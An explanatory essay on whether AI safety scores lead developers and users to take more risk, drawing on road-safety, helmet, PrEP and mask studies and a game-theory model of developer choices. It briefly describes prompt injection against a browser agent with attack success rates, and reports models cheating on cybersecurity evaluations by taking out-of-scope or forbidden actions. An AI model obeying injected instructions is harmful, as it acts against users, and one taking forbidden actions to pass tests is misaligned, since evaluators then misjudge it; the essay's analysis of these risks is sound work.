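# Do Safety Scores Lead AI Developers, Regulators and Users to Accept More Risk?

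## Risk compensation and safety scores: what the terms mean

Risk compensation is the tendency to take more risk when something becomes safer or someone declares it safer. The idea comes from injury research, which James Hedlund reviewed in a 2000 lecture, describing it as the theory that people "use up" additional safety through riskier actions. A driver with better brakes may follow the car in front more closely. Researchers have disputed the size of the effect on the roads since at least 1975, when the economist Sam Peltzman claimed that riskier driving had cancelled virtually all the benefit of American car-safety rules. The question now applies to artificial intelligence because AI companies publish safety scores (any numbers offered as evidence of safety) and rely partly on them to decide how many people may use a system and what it may do. No study has yet measured the effect inside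 an AI company.

A browser tool from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a concrete example of the problem. The tool lets Claude read web pages, click links and fill in forms using the user's logins. Its main weakness is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email and the model follows them as if they came from the user. Anthropic opened the tool to 1,000 subscribers in August 2025 and promised wider access as safety measures improved. Its *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reported that attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without defences and 11.2% with them. That November Anthropic measured 1.4%, on a different test, for a new model with better safeguards. It wrote that the improvements had "informed our decision" to admit every subscriber to its Max plan, but warned that a 1% success rate was still a meaningful risk. In 2026, Anthropic's *Claude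 in Chrome is generally available* reported success rates of 0 to 0.3% for the newest models with all safeguards running. With that release, Anthropic opened the tool to every paid plan and let Claude act by default without asking the user to approve each step.

Attacks now succeed far less often, but the tool has more users and more freedom to act. The world is safer only if the lower success rate reduces risk more than the wider use and greater freedom increase it.

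### The offset

Expected harm is the harm rate multiplied by exposure. The harm rate is the number of harms per unit of use. Exposure is how much, how widely or how boldly people use the system.

Suppose a system causes 10 harms per million uses and people use it a million times a year. Engineers then cut the rate to 2 per million. If use stayed the same, yearly harm would fall from 10 to 2, a reduction of 8. But the lower rate encourages people to use the system 3 million times a year, so harm falls only to 6, a reduction of 4. The offset is the share of the expected reduction that is lost to increased use, in this case 50%.

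| Uses per year after the improvement | Harms per year | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2 | 0% |
| 3 million | 6 | 50% |
| 5 million | 10 | 100% |
| 7 million | 14 | 150% |

If the harm rate falls by a factor of k and exposure grows by a factor of g, the offset is (g − 1) / (k − 1). In the example, k is 5 and g is 3, so the offset is 2/4. The break-even point is g = k. After a fivefold cut in the rate, a fivefold increase in use returns total harm to its original level, and any further growth raises it above that level.

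Traffic researchers have used an equivalent formula for decades. In *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, Evans (1991) wrote the actual change in safety as (1 + f) times the change that engineers would expect if nobody altered their behaviour. An f of −0.5 is an offset of 50%, and −1 is an offset of 100%. A positive f means people became more careful, so safety improved by more than the engineers expected. In one experiment he describes, researchers asked drivers in a stationary car to cross in front of an oncoming one. A setting with stronger acceleration gave the drivers an extra half-second of safety margin, and they responded by accepting gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, an offset of 74%.

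Evans disliked the term "risk compensation" because reactions to safety measures vary more widely than it implies, and because it assumes an explanation that nobody has established. The second objection is important for AI, where use grows for many reasons besides safety. In Anthropic's November 2025 test, an older model with the old safeguards let through 10.7% of attacks, against 1.4% for the new model and safeguards. With a rate about 7.6 times lower, and users and attackers otherwise behaving as before, total harm would return to the pilot's level once the tool had about 7,600 users. A whole subscription tier very probably has more people than that. But use may have grown even without the safety gain, since pilots are deliberately small and Anthropic had called browser-using AI "inevitable" and noted that rival agents were already emerging. Only the extra use caused by the safety gain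 counts as risk compensation. Estimating it requires guessing how far Anthropic would have widened access if the rate had stayed at 10.7%. The company's statements suggest that it would have widened access less, but not how much less.

Counting users also doesn't measure how boldly they use an agent. An agent that can send money exposes its user to more risk than one that can only read, even if both resist the same share of attacks.

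Extra exposure is not a mistake in itself. At 3 million uses in the example, harm is down by two fifths and people get three times as much use out of the system. At 7 million, there are 4 more harms a year than at the start, but the added benefits might be worth it. Driving further because cars have become safer can likewise be a reasonable choice. Extra exposure becomes a problem when the person deciding has the harm rate wrong, or when the harm falls on people who get none of the benefit. Averages can also mislead because they are a poor measure of tail risk, the risk of rare and very large harms.

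### Four routes from a score to more accepted risk

In the simplest route, people respond to a real improvement. Defences get better, the score reflects this, and the developer or user takes more risk than before. The drivers in the acceleration experiment did this, as their car really was quicker. Because the harm rate has fallen, total harm can still fall, and the open question is how much of the improvement the extra risk-taking offsets.

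The harm is greater when people respond to a score that overstates safety. If the score in the worked example falls from 10 to 2 but the true rate falls only to 8, tripling use produces 24 harms a year instead of 6. Anthropic's test results show how easily a score can overstate safety. With the safeguards of November 2025, its Opus 4.5 model let through 1.4% of attacks on that month's test. On a newer test, with stronger attacks from professional red-teamers (people hired to break a system), the same model with the strongest safeguards of that period let through 16.7%. The tests differ in several ways, and neither measures the rate that users meet in practice, but anyone who had planned around 1.4% would have been badly unprepared for the stronger attackers. Evans reports a similar problem on roads. In a five-year study, cars struck about twice as many pedestrians at painted crosswalks as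 at unpainted ones, relative to the number of people crossing. He suggests that the paint gave pedestrians a sense of security that drivers' behaviour did not justify.

A third route is a rule that ties permitted exposure to the score, so exposure can rise even if nobody feels safer. Bank regulators did this with Value at Risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. In AI, OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model with "High" dangerous capability until the company judges that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk. Such a rule can restrict exposure as well as allow more of it. Its effect depends heavily on whether the score is right, because an error in the score becomes an error in what the rule permits.

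Finally, someone can change the score or the limit itself. More risk can then become acceptable even if the system is no safer and tests no better. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause on their own if they approached their red lines. This is weak evidence of risk compensation because some of them cited what competitors were doing, and a company under competitive pressure might loosen a limit regardless of its safety scores. Changes can also make the standard stricter. Once its newest models scored 0% on its first prompt-injection test, Anthropic replaced that test with a harder one.

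### Crowding out and gaming

Risk compensation is easy to confuse with crowding out, which happens when one party does more safety work and others respond by doing less. Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, describes a simple game in which neither can arise. A lab first fixes its own safety work and its system's capabilities, and outsiders then add safety work. Anything they add raises the chance of survival, because the lab cannot respond. Real developers can respond by cutting their own safety work (crowding out), so that the harm rate falls less than the outsiders hoped, or by building or releasing something riskier (risk compensation). A funder worried about crowding out would watch what the lab spends on safety, while one worried about risk compensation would watch what it deploys.

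Gaming a metric means improving the number without improving what it is meant to measure. A developer could do this by training a model on the test questions, which is why some testers keep their questions private. Gaming involves no extra risk-taking by itself, but it does harm when someone believes the result and widens access to the model.

AI models can spoil a test without any human intending it. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested on its cybersecurity evaluations tried to cheat at least some of the time, by taking an out-of-scope or forbidden action to reach the goal. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. If such cheating goes undetected, the score measures something other than what the testers intended. In this case it would make a model look more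 skilled at hacking rather than safer, which could lead a company to be too careful.

### What a frontier safety framework contains

The scores that matter most for release decisions feed into frontier safety frameworks, which are published company policies that link dangerous capabilities to safeguards and decisions. The evaluation organisation METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve policies that companies had published by December of that year.

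A typical framework starts from a threat model, an account of how an AI system could contribute to a catastrophe, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon. The company uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, a predefined level of dangerous ability. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology is meaningful help that enables a novice to create a known biological threat. The company then tests its models, ideally in a way that draws out their full ability, and a model that reaches the threshold needs stronger safeguards. Some safeguards protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft. Others limit misuse by customers, through refusals, filters, monitoring or restricted access. The risk that remains is called the residual risk, and someone has to decide whether it is acceptable. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation,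 leadership approves or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision.

METR found deployment safeguards in all twelve frameworks, capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Only seven contained commitments to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing. All twelve provide for revision, and companies do revise them. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was preparing another version of its framework.

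Most thresholds are written in words rather than numbers. xAI and Magic rely on numerical benchmarks, but Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they are more flexible. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) notes that the field lacks clear methods for defining acceptable risk or for linking capabilities to it. In most companies, then, a test result informs a human decision but does not settle it. This lets the people deciding be cautious, but a good score can also reassure them more than it should.

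### Which numbers go in

Capability tests measure what a model could do if someone misused it or it acted on its own, for instance whether it can break into a simulated company network. A low score is reassuring and can keep the model below the threshold for extra safeguards.

Safeguard tests measure how well a model's defences hold, usually as a refusal rate or an attack success rate. The attack success rate depends heavily on how many tries the attacker gets. The security company Gray Swan runs a public dashboard, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. It gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's defences against chemical misuse, which is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker with ten tries would succeed at least once about 13% of the time against Astra and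 44% against Neon. Real attempts are not independent, because a persistent attacker learns from failure. Bengio and colleagues estimate that skilled attackers with ten tries succeed about half the time against models released up to mid-2025.

An attack success rate is the chance that an attack works once someone has launched it. Even a perfectly accurate one would not be a harm rate, because calculating harms per million uses also requires knowing how often people attack and how much damage a successful attack does.

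Outside indices are even further from a harm rate, because they mostly grade companies rather than systems. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, covering how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. The Future of Life Institute's index covers a wider range of topics, with 37 indicators ranging from benchmark results to whistleblower protection. Seven experts grade nine companies, and the institute averages their grades. In July 2026 Anthropic ranked first with a C+ and Mistral last with an F. These grades reflect opinions about a company's conduct, and they would stay the same if its products had ten times as many users.

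## How much people offset seat belts, helmets and masks

Nearly all measurements of risk compensation come from people who drive, wear or take something that protects them. Estimates range from no offset to a complete loss of the expected gain. The estimated offset is small for seat belts and nearly complete for anti-lock brakes, a difference that helps explain when people compensate.

### Peltzman and the seat-belt laws

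In the mid-1960s the US government began requiring seat belts, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns, dual braking systems and stronger windscreens in cars. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would be 20% higher without such devices. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) describes how Peltzman checked that forecast against American accident data from 1947 to 1972. He estimated how death rates before regulation had varied with alcohol, young drivers, speed, income, the cost of accidents and a time trend, then projected the death rate for the regulated years without the rules. The actual rate was no lower than the projected one. Car occupants seemed to have become slightly safer, but more pedestrians had died and accidents that damaged property had become more common.

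In Peltzman's explanation, drivers accept a higher chance of dying in exchange for speed and excitement. A seat belt makes risky driving less deadly, so they do more of it. How much more depends on their tastes, and a driver could easily keep most of the extra safety. The theory allows an offset of 10% as readily as 100%, so the near-total offset was a finding from the data. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, a monograph from the same year, Peltzman (1975) made the milder claim that the evidence broadly fitted some increase in risk-taking by drivers.

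Later studies weakened Peltzman's evidence. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected that Peltzman had combined death rates that he should have kept separate and had used poor proxies for some variables. When Robertson accounted for the different roles of cars and motorcycles and dropped the worst proxies, the same model indicated that regulation had saved lives. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the model on richer data and found little or no offset. Crandall and Graham, whose 1984 study Vrolix summarises, found some extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far fewer than the lives saved inside cars. In an interview published as Peltzman and Strong's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman called his study "a primitive piece of work" and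 said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He still defended the theory and said that the continuing debate was about the size of the response in particular cases.

Laws requiring seat belt use offer a cleaner test, because a belt protects only the person wearing it. If belts make drivers careless, more pedestrians and cyclists should die even as deaths inside cars fall. Vrolix describes two early studies that found this pattern, Harvey and Durbin (1986) and Evans and Graham (1991). Two later studies mostly did not find it: Cohen and Einav's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* and Anderson, Liang and Sabia's *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (2022).

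| Researchers | Data | Harm to people in cars | Harm to people outside cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey and Durbin | Britain, 1969–84 | Down 23% for drivers | Up 7.8% for pedestrians, 13.4% for cyclists |
| Evans and Graham | US states, 1975–87 | Down about 8% | Up 8.7% for pedestrians, 14.3% for cyclists, in states with weaker enforcement |
| Cohen and Einav | US states, 1983–97 | Down 4% to 6% | No significant change |
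| Anderson and colleagues | US states, 1983–2019 | Down 5% to 9% under the stricter laws | No significant change in most models |

Even the studies that support Peltzman's theory imply a modest offset. In the 1980s and 1990s, about 35,000 car occupants and 5,000 other road users died each year in the United States. An 8% fall in occupant deaths would save 2,800 lives a year, while a 9% rise in deaths among other road users would add 450 deaths, about a sixth as many.

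Cohen and Einav also showed that a simple comparison can get the direction of the effect wrong. Across states, higher belt use went with more occupant deaths, but when they compared each state with itself over time, it went with fewer. The estimated benefit nearly doubled when they used only the changes in belt use that the laws had produced. The likely reason is that people buckle up where and when driving is dangerous, so a raw comparison mixes the effect of belts with the effect of that danger. Cohen and Einav think this bias probably explains why some earlier researchers found that belts raised deaths both inside and outside cars. They could reproduce some of the earlier evidence for compensation, but it was no longer statistically significant once they corrected for the bias.

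Cohen and Einav's estimate of the benefit was still well below the official one. They calculated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the government had forecast 5,536. This shortfall of 46% to 73% may reflect an overly high forecast rather than more careless driving. If careless driving had cancelled that much of the benefit, deaths among people outside cars should have risen noticeably, and they found no significant rise.

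Anderson and colleagues repeated the analysis with 22 more years of data, during which 21 states started to let police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt. The results for occupants barely changed. The results for everyone else were null, with a few exceptions. For instance, when the researchers gave populous states more weight, allowing these stops was associated with more deaths outside cars in three of four models. So a small offset remains possible.

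Experiments suggest that some drivers go faster when they wear a belt. Vrolix reports that in a go-kart experiment by Streff and Geller, people who first drove without a belt sped up after putting one on. Janssen had Dutch drivers who normally went without belts wear them on a 105-kilometre motorway route, and they also drove faster. In a follow-up, new wearers showed signs of driving faster and following other cars more closely. These findings are compatible with the null results on deaths if the changes in driving were small or faded in ordinary traffic.

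### Risk homeostasis

The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a much stronger claim than Peltzman. According to his theory of risk homeostasis, people have a target level of risk and adjust their behavior until the risk they perceive matches it. Drivers would speed up when they feel safer than their target and slow down when they feel less safe. If so, a safety device reduces accidents only until people adjust to it, and its eventual offset is 100%. Lasting gains would require lowering the target, which Wilde hoped to do with measures such as rewarding drivers who had not crashed.

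The standard example for the theory that people adjust their behavior to keep risk constant is Sweden's 1967 switch from driving on the left to driving on the right. Deaths and injuries fell sharply at once, but accident rates returned to their old level within a year. This fits just as well with drivers being nervous on an unfamiliar side of the road and then getting used to it. The switch also gave nobody lasting protection, so it is weak evidence about how people respond to devices that do.

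Most researchers accept that people adapt to safety measures but reject Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, which holds that people return to a fixed target level of risk. Wilde did not explain how people set their targets or how anyone could measure one, so his defenders can fit almost any accident figures to the theory by supposing that the target has moved. The seat-belt results are also hard to reconcile with the theory. Evans and Graham rejected it because the fall in occupant deaths was about as large as engineers had predicted. Drivers also had years to adjust to strict laws, but in Anderson and colleagues' data the reduction was at least as large four or more years after a law took effect as in its first year.

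Part of the confusion comes from treating risk compensation and risk homeostasis as one idea. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* points out that compensation requires only that one protective behaviour leads people into another, riskier one. Homeostasis adds a psychological mechanism that restores a preferred level of perceived risk. Evidence that drivers with better brakes go faster doesn't show that they have a target level of risk. However, homeostasis is still presented as settled science. Clemson News' *The safer you feel, the less safely you might behave* calls "risk compensation or risk homeostasis" a single well-established phenomenon and explains it by analogy with a thermostat.

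### Brakes and driver warnings

The best evidence of a large offset comes from anti-lock brakes, which keep the wheels from locking in a hard stop so the driver can still steer. In a trial that Vrolix describes, Aschenbrenner and Biehl followed Munich taxi drivers for several years. Some of the taxis had anti-lock brakes, and the rest were otherwise identical. The taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents, though the difference was small enough to be chance. Their drivers went faster, turned more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and more often forced someone to swerve or brake to avoid a collision. If the brakes would have prevented some crashes had driving stayed the same, these drivers offset the whole gain. Taxi drivers may be an extreme case, because they gain more than most people from arriving sooner.

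Sagberg and colleagues filmed taxis between Oslo and its airport and found a similar difference in driving style. Taxis with anti-lock brakes drove 2.2 seconds behind the car in front, compared with 2.8 seconds for taxis without them. At 80 kilometres an hour, that difference is about 13 metres.

Crash statistics for ordinary cars are more ambiguous. Evans and Gerrish found that on wet roads, anti-lock brakes cut a car's risk of hitting the one ahead by 32% but raised its risk of being hit from behind by 30%, so the net change was close to zero. The extra rear impacts need not involve any change in behaviour, because a car that stops faster is more likely to be hit by a car behind it with worse brakes. The dry-road results are better evidence that drivers compensated. Cars with anti-lock brakes were 23% more likely to run into a moving car ahead, with a wide margin of error, and it is hard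 to see why better brakes would cause that unless drivers were going faster or following more closely.

Several researchers in Vrolix's review concluded that drivers compensate more for devices that prevent accidents, such as better brakes, than for devices that reduce injuries, such as seat belts. A driver feels better brakes at every hard stop and quickly learns what they can do, but notices no effect from a belt or an airbag until a crash. The evidence on airbags is mixed. Peterson and colleagues concluded that drivers with airbags were more aggressive and killed more people outside their own cars, but Harless and Hoffer later attributed the pattern to the kind of driver who chose a car with an airbag.

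The same doubt applies to a much larger study of newer technology. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2023) matched every speeding ticket that Israeli police issued in 2018 with records of 2.6 million cars. It covered systems that warn drivers when they drift out of their lane, get too close to the car ahead or approach a pedestrian. Models with one of these systems had about 11% to 14% more speeding tickets than comparable models without it. When the researchers accounted for parking tickets as a sign of general rule-breaking, the association remained only for models whose drivers also collected parking tickets.

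The results may mean that warning systems embolden drivers who already break rules and leave others unaffected. But the data cover 6,318 car models in a single year and do not follow individual drivers, so the pattern could also arise because people who like to speed prefer models with these systems. The study also measures speeding tickets, not crashes, and a driver who speeds a little more but gets a warning before hitting a pedestrian may still be safer overall. It therefore gives no estimate of the offset, but it does suggest that a minority of drivers can compensate a great deal even when the average is near zero.

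### Helmets and HIV prevention

Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, fitted laboratory participants with an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. They presented the helmet only as a mount, and nothing in the tasks could have injured anyone's head. Participants in the helmet group still scored significantly higher on measures of risk-taking. Gamble and Walker suggest that the helmet unconsciously brought safety to mind. If they are right, people can take more risk without any real protection and without deciding to. But laboratory scores may not predict how people behave in traffic.

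Vertlib and colleagues review studies of actual cycling, whose results conflict. Schleinitz and colleagues found that cyclists with helmets rode no faster than those without, while Messiah found that men rode faster with a helmet but women did not. A meta-analysis by Høye concluded that helmets reduced injuries and that evidence of any adverse effect was limited. The net result is clearer for motorcycles. Sass and Zimmerman found that American helmet laws were associated with 29% to 33% fewer deaths, so any extra risks riders took fell far short of cancelling the protection.

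In HIV prevention, protection against one harm may increase exposure to others. Pre-exposure prophylaxis, or PrEP, is medicine that people without HIV take to avoid catching it, but it does not prevent other sexually transmitted infections. Doctors and officials worried that users would stop using condoms. Rojas Castro, Delabre and Molina (2019), in *Give PrEP a chance*, argue that this worry has delayed a useful drug and that the field should drop the concept of risk compensation. They are advocates, but the studies they cite support distinguishing a change in behaviour from a loss of protection.

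In a British trial of PrEP, about half of the 41 people interviewed reported taking more risks. A review of follow-up studies found signs of less condom use, perhaps mainly among men who were already having sex without condoms. Another review found that PrEP protected every population studied against HIV, and found no evidence of risk compensation. Rojas Castro and colleagues conclude that behaviour has not undermined the drug's effectiveness, so risk compensation appears to offset little of its protection against HIV. The effect on other infections is harder to judge. Diagnoses have risen among users, but rates were rising before the drug arrived, and the frequent testing in PrEP programmes finds infections that would otherwise go unnoticed.

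A decisive experiment would compare people who believe a drug protects them with people who believe it does not, but Rojas Castro and colleagues point out that this would be unethical. Researchers have to use comparisons that cannot clearly separate the effect of believing one is protected from the effects of the protection itself and of being the sort of person who seeks it.

### Why the mask studies disagree

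During the COVID-19 pandemic, almost every American state ordered people to wear masks in public, on different dates. Yan, Bayham and colleagues (2021), in *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic*, used the staggered dates as a natural experiment. They compared phone-location data from the two weeks before and after each order, adjusting for case numbers, weather, business reopenings and people's growing weariness with staying at home. After an order, people spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes a day at home, a drop of roughly 2% to 4%, and visited some businesses more often, most notably restaurants.

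The extra 24 minutes away from home do not show that the orders backfired. If someone had been spending five hours a day away from home, 24 more minutes would add 8% to their exposure, so a mask would need to cut the risk per hour by only about 7% to keep the total from rising. The calculation is less clear for restaurants, because people take masks off to eat, and an extra hour there may carry much more risk than an hour in a hardware shop. Yan and colleagues say that the net effect on transmission is unclear. Most but not all comparisons between neighbouring states showed a fall in time at home after an order.

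*Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Millest, Saeed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 47 papers and found no consistent evidence for or against compensation. Results on physical distancing differed sharply between laboratory and field experiments. People kept less distance from someone in a mask in 10 of 13 laboratory experiments, but kept the same distance or more in five of six field experiments.

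One of the laboratory experiments suggests a reason. It also measured how far apart people stood when masks were not part of the situation. People kept about that same distance from a masked person and stood further from an unmasked one. Without this baseline, masks would have seemed to draw people closer, when in fact people were backing away from bare faces. Whether that counts as compensation depends on which distance a researcher treats as normal.

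Other disagreements come from what the studies measure. Phone data show how long people were out, but not whether they wore masks. People in surveys exaggerate how well they follow the rules, by up to a factor of five according to research that Millest and colleagues cite. In street observations, people who wear masks voluntarily may be more careful in general, which would hide compensation. Governments often issued mask orders alongside decisions to reopen, which could make compensation appear where there was none. A trial like Munich's, with otherwise identical equipment and direct observation of behaviour, deserves the most trust of the designs described here, but very few studies come close to it.

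### Hedlund's conditions and a published safety score

Hedlund proposed four conditions, listed by Vrolix, for judging whether people will compensate for a safety measure. People must notice the measure. It must affect them, by changing either the task or how safe they feel. They must have a reason to behave differently, and they must be free to do so. Anti-lock brakes in a taxi meet all four. Drivers notice a seat belt when they put it on, but it doesn't change how the car handles. Hedlund wrote in 2000, when most of the road evidence was already available, so the conditions are better read as a summary of past results than as a tested theory.

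They apply quite naturally to an AI company that publishes a safety score. The company notices the score because its own staff usually run the tests and write up the results, but many customers never see it. The score affects the company most when a decision depends on it. A number in an appendix may change nothing, but a safeguard result that a review group needs before release can lead the group to approve a release it would otherwise have rejected.

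AI companies also have a stronger motive than most drivers to take more risk after a safety gain. A driver who speeds gets home a few minutes earlier, whereas a company that releases a product more widely gains customers and keeps up with its rivals. Companies also largely decide for themselves who gets access to a system and what it may do without asking. Anthropic's browser tool met all four conditions: the company measured a lower attack rate, treated it as a reason for wider access, stood to gain commercially from expanding and controlled the rollout itself. A binding outside limit on users or permissions would remove much of this control and, on Hedlund's reasoning, much of the risk compensation.

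The conditions don't determine how large the offset would be, and it can't be estimated from road data. Drivers feel how a car responds and learn from frequent near misses, whereas an AI company relies on a score, and serious harms may be too rare to show that the score is wrong. Drivers also risk their own lives, while a company can pass much of the harm to users and strangers, which is a reason to expect it to offset more of the safety gain. But a company also has lawyers, reviewers and a reputation to protect, and any of these might limit the extra risk it takes.

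The closest parallel to a score in these studies may be a COVID test, which gives people information but no protection. Millest and colleagues describe two studies of how people responded to testing. Jones Ritten and colleagues surveyed students at two American universities and found that those who took more tests went to more risky events, as did those who believed more strongly that testing protected them. Ludema and colleagues ran a randomised trial of antibody tests and found that the results, positive or negative, did not significantly change how careful people were. The trial has the stronger design, because sociable students in the survey may well have sought tests because they were already going to parties. But both studies looked at individuals making decisions about their own health, not organisations that needed a good result before they could sell something.

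## Why a developer may build something riskier when safety improves

An AI developer decides what to build, whereas drivers and cyclists only decide how to use equipment that someone else designed. The developer can therefore respond to better safety by building a more powerful system as well as by using the old one more widely. In economists' and political scientists' models of this response, the added risk offsets anywhere from none of the safety gain to well over 100% of it, depending largely on how much the developer was holding back beforehand.

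### A model with one developer

Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* describes a game with two moves. People outside the company do an amount of safety work, S. The developer then chooses C, which stands for how capable its system is and how widely it deploys it. After that the system either causes a catastrophe or turns out to be safe. The chance of survival is

P = e^(−C/S)

If C is zero, survival is certain. Raising C lowers the chance of survival, but more slowly when S is large.

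If everyone survives, the developer's payoff is C + k, where k is the value it places on a world without the system. (This k is unrelated to the one in the offset formula.) A catastrophe counts as zero, so a developer with a positive k would rather have no system than a catastrophe. Its expected payoff is P(C + k), and it chooses C to maximize this.

A little more capability raises the payoff from survival by a proportion of 1/(C + k) per unit and lowers the chance of survival by a proportion of 1/S. The developer keeps adding capability until the two are equal, which happens at C = S − k. If S is smaller than k, it builds nothing. Putting C = S − k into the survival formula gives

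P = e^(−(1 − k/S))

When k is positive, P falls as S rises, so more safety work makes a catastrophe more likely. If k is 1, the developer builds nothing at S = 1 and survival is certain. When safety work doubles from S = 2 to S = 4, the developer raises C from 1 to 3, and the chance of survival falls from 0.61 to 0.47. If the developer had kept C at 1, the chance would have risen to 0.78. The increase in C therefore offsets about 180% of the gain that the extra safety work would have produced.

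This happens because doubling S halves the proportional fall in the chance of survival from each extra unit of capability, and the developer responds by doubling C + k. Since k is fixed, C more than doubles, here from 1 to 3, while S only doubles. Trammell compares safety work to an advance in carrot farming, which makes carrots cheaper and leads a shopper to buy more carrots and perhaps fewer potatoes. In the model, capability corresponds to carrots and survival to potatoes, and safety work reduces how much survival the developer gives up for more capability.

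The effect of safety work on survival depends on the sign of k. If k is zero, the developer thinks a world without its system is as bad as a catastrophe, and the chance of survival is 0.37 however much safety work anyone does. Wilde predicted the same 100% offset for drivers, but here it arises without any target level of risk. If k is negative, the developer is more reckless at every level of S, but safety work still improves the chance of survival. With k = −1, it rises from 0.22 at S = 2 to 0.29 at S = 4. So in this model, safety work has the worst results when the developer has the most reason to be careful.

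The developer is acting rationally throughout. With k = 1, its expected payoff rises from 1 to 1.2 to 1.9 as S goes from 1 to 2 to 4. But other people may lose. If someone gains as much from the system as the developer does but values a world without it at 10, their expected payoff falls from 10 to 6.7 to 6.1 over the same values of S.

Trammell chose the exponential curve because it is easy to work with. He also tried a curve, P = 1 − C²/S, on which small amounts of capability are almost harmless. When k is zero, the probability of survival is again the same however much safety work is done, this time two thirds.

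### What happens when capability has a limit

A less realistic assumption is that the developer can always gain by raising C. In practice it will run short of computing power, money or customers. Suppose C cannot go above 3. The developer reaches this limit at S = 4 and cannot raise C any further as safety improves. The chance of survival therefore falls at first and then rises slowly. It returns to 0.61, its level at S = 2, when S = 6, then reaches 0.69 at S = 8, 0.83 at S = 16 and 0.95 at about S = 58.

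Aviation fits this pattern fairly well. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes than now. Early safety improvements led to more crashes by making mass air travel possible. Later improvements made each flight much safer, and riskier flying offset little of that gain because passengers would benefit very little from it. Trammell expects more compensation in NASCAR racing, where driving slightly faster can win the race, and notes that the evidence for a large effect there seems especially strong.

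### When the developer believes a flattering score

So far the developer has known exactly how much safety work there is. Suppose instead that a score leads it to believe there is twice as much. It will choose C = 2S − k. At S = 2, with k = 1 and no limit on capability, it picks C = 3 instead of 1, and the chance of survival drops from 0.61 to 0.22.

| Safety work (S) | Survival if the developer is right about S | Same, with C limited to 3 | Survival if it believes S is double | Same, with C limited to 3 |
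|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 0.39 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.83 |

Without a limit, the false belief cuts survival to 37% of what it would otherwise be, at every S in the table. But survival falls as S rises whether or not the developer is right. A developer that always believes S is twice its true value still notices when S doubles, so it reacts to improvements in the same proportion as a well-informed one.

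With a limit on capability, the misled developer reaches the limit sooner, at S = 2, and survival starts to recover from there. From S = 4, the well-informed developer is at the limit too, so the false belief makes no difference. A flattering score therefore lowers survival when accurate information would have led the developer to choose less capability.

A score that exaggerates improvements is worse than one that is too high by a constant factor. Suppose the developer believes safety work amounts to S² when it is really S. When S doubles from 2 to 4, the developer thinks safety work has quadrupled from 4 to 16. It then raises C from 3 to 15, and the chance of survival falls from 0.22 to 0.02. A company could make this mistake if it tuned its defences to one test, so that its score improved much faster than its safety. Trammell concludes that people choosing safety projects should, other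 things equal, prefer work that reduces risk by more than developers think it does.

### Are developers holding back at all?

The most direct objection to applying this model to AI is that developers aren't showing much restraint. A company that would build and release nearly the same system if it had no safety concerns has little extra risk to take, so safety work simply reduces the risk.

Trammell largely accepted this as a description of 2024. He thought AI systems were not yet very capable or very dangerous, so safety worries were not holding developers back much. He expected that to change once developers could build systems that promised enormous benefits but carried large risks. They would then have a strong reason to hold back, and better safety could persuade them to go ahead. He did not claim to know whether the effect would be large in AI.

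Developers now hold some things back for safety reasons. In one small example, Anthropic limited its first browser pilot to 1,000 users. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, advocated slowing capability development so that safety research could catch up, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. But a company that wants everyone to slow down may not be willing to do so alone, and the offset depends on what companies would actually do differently if safety improved.

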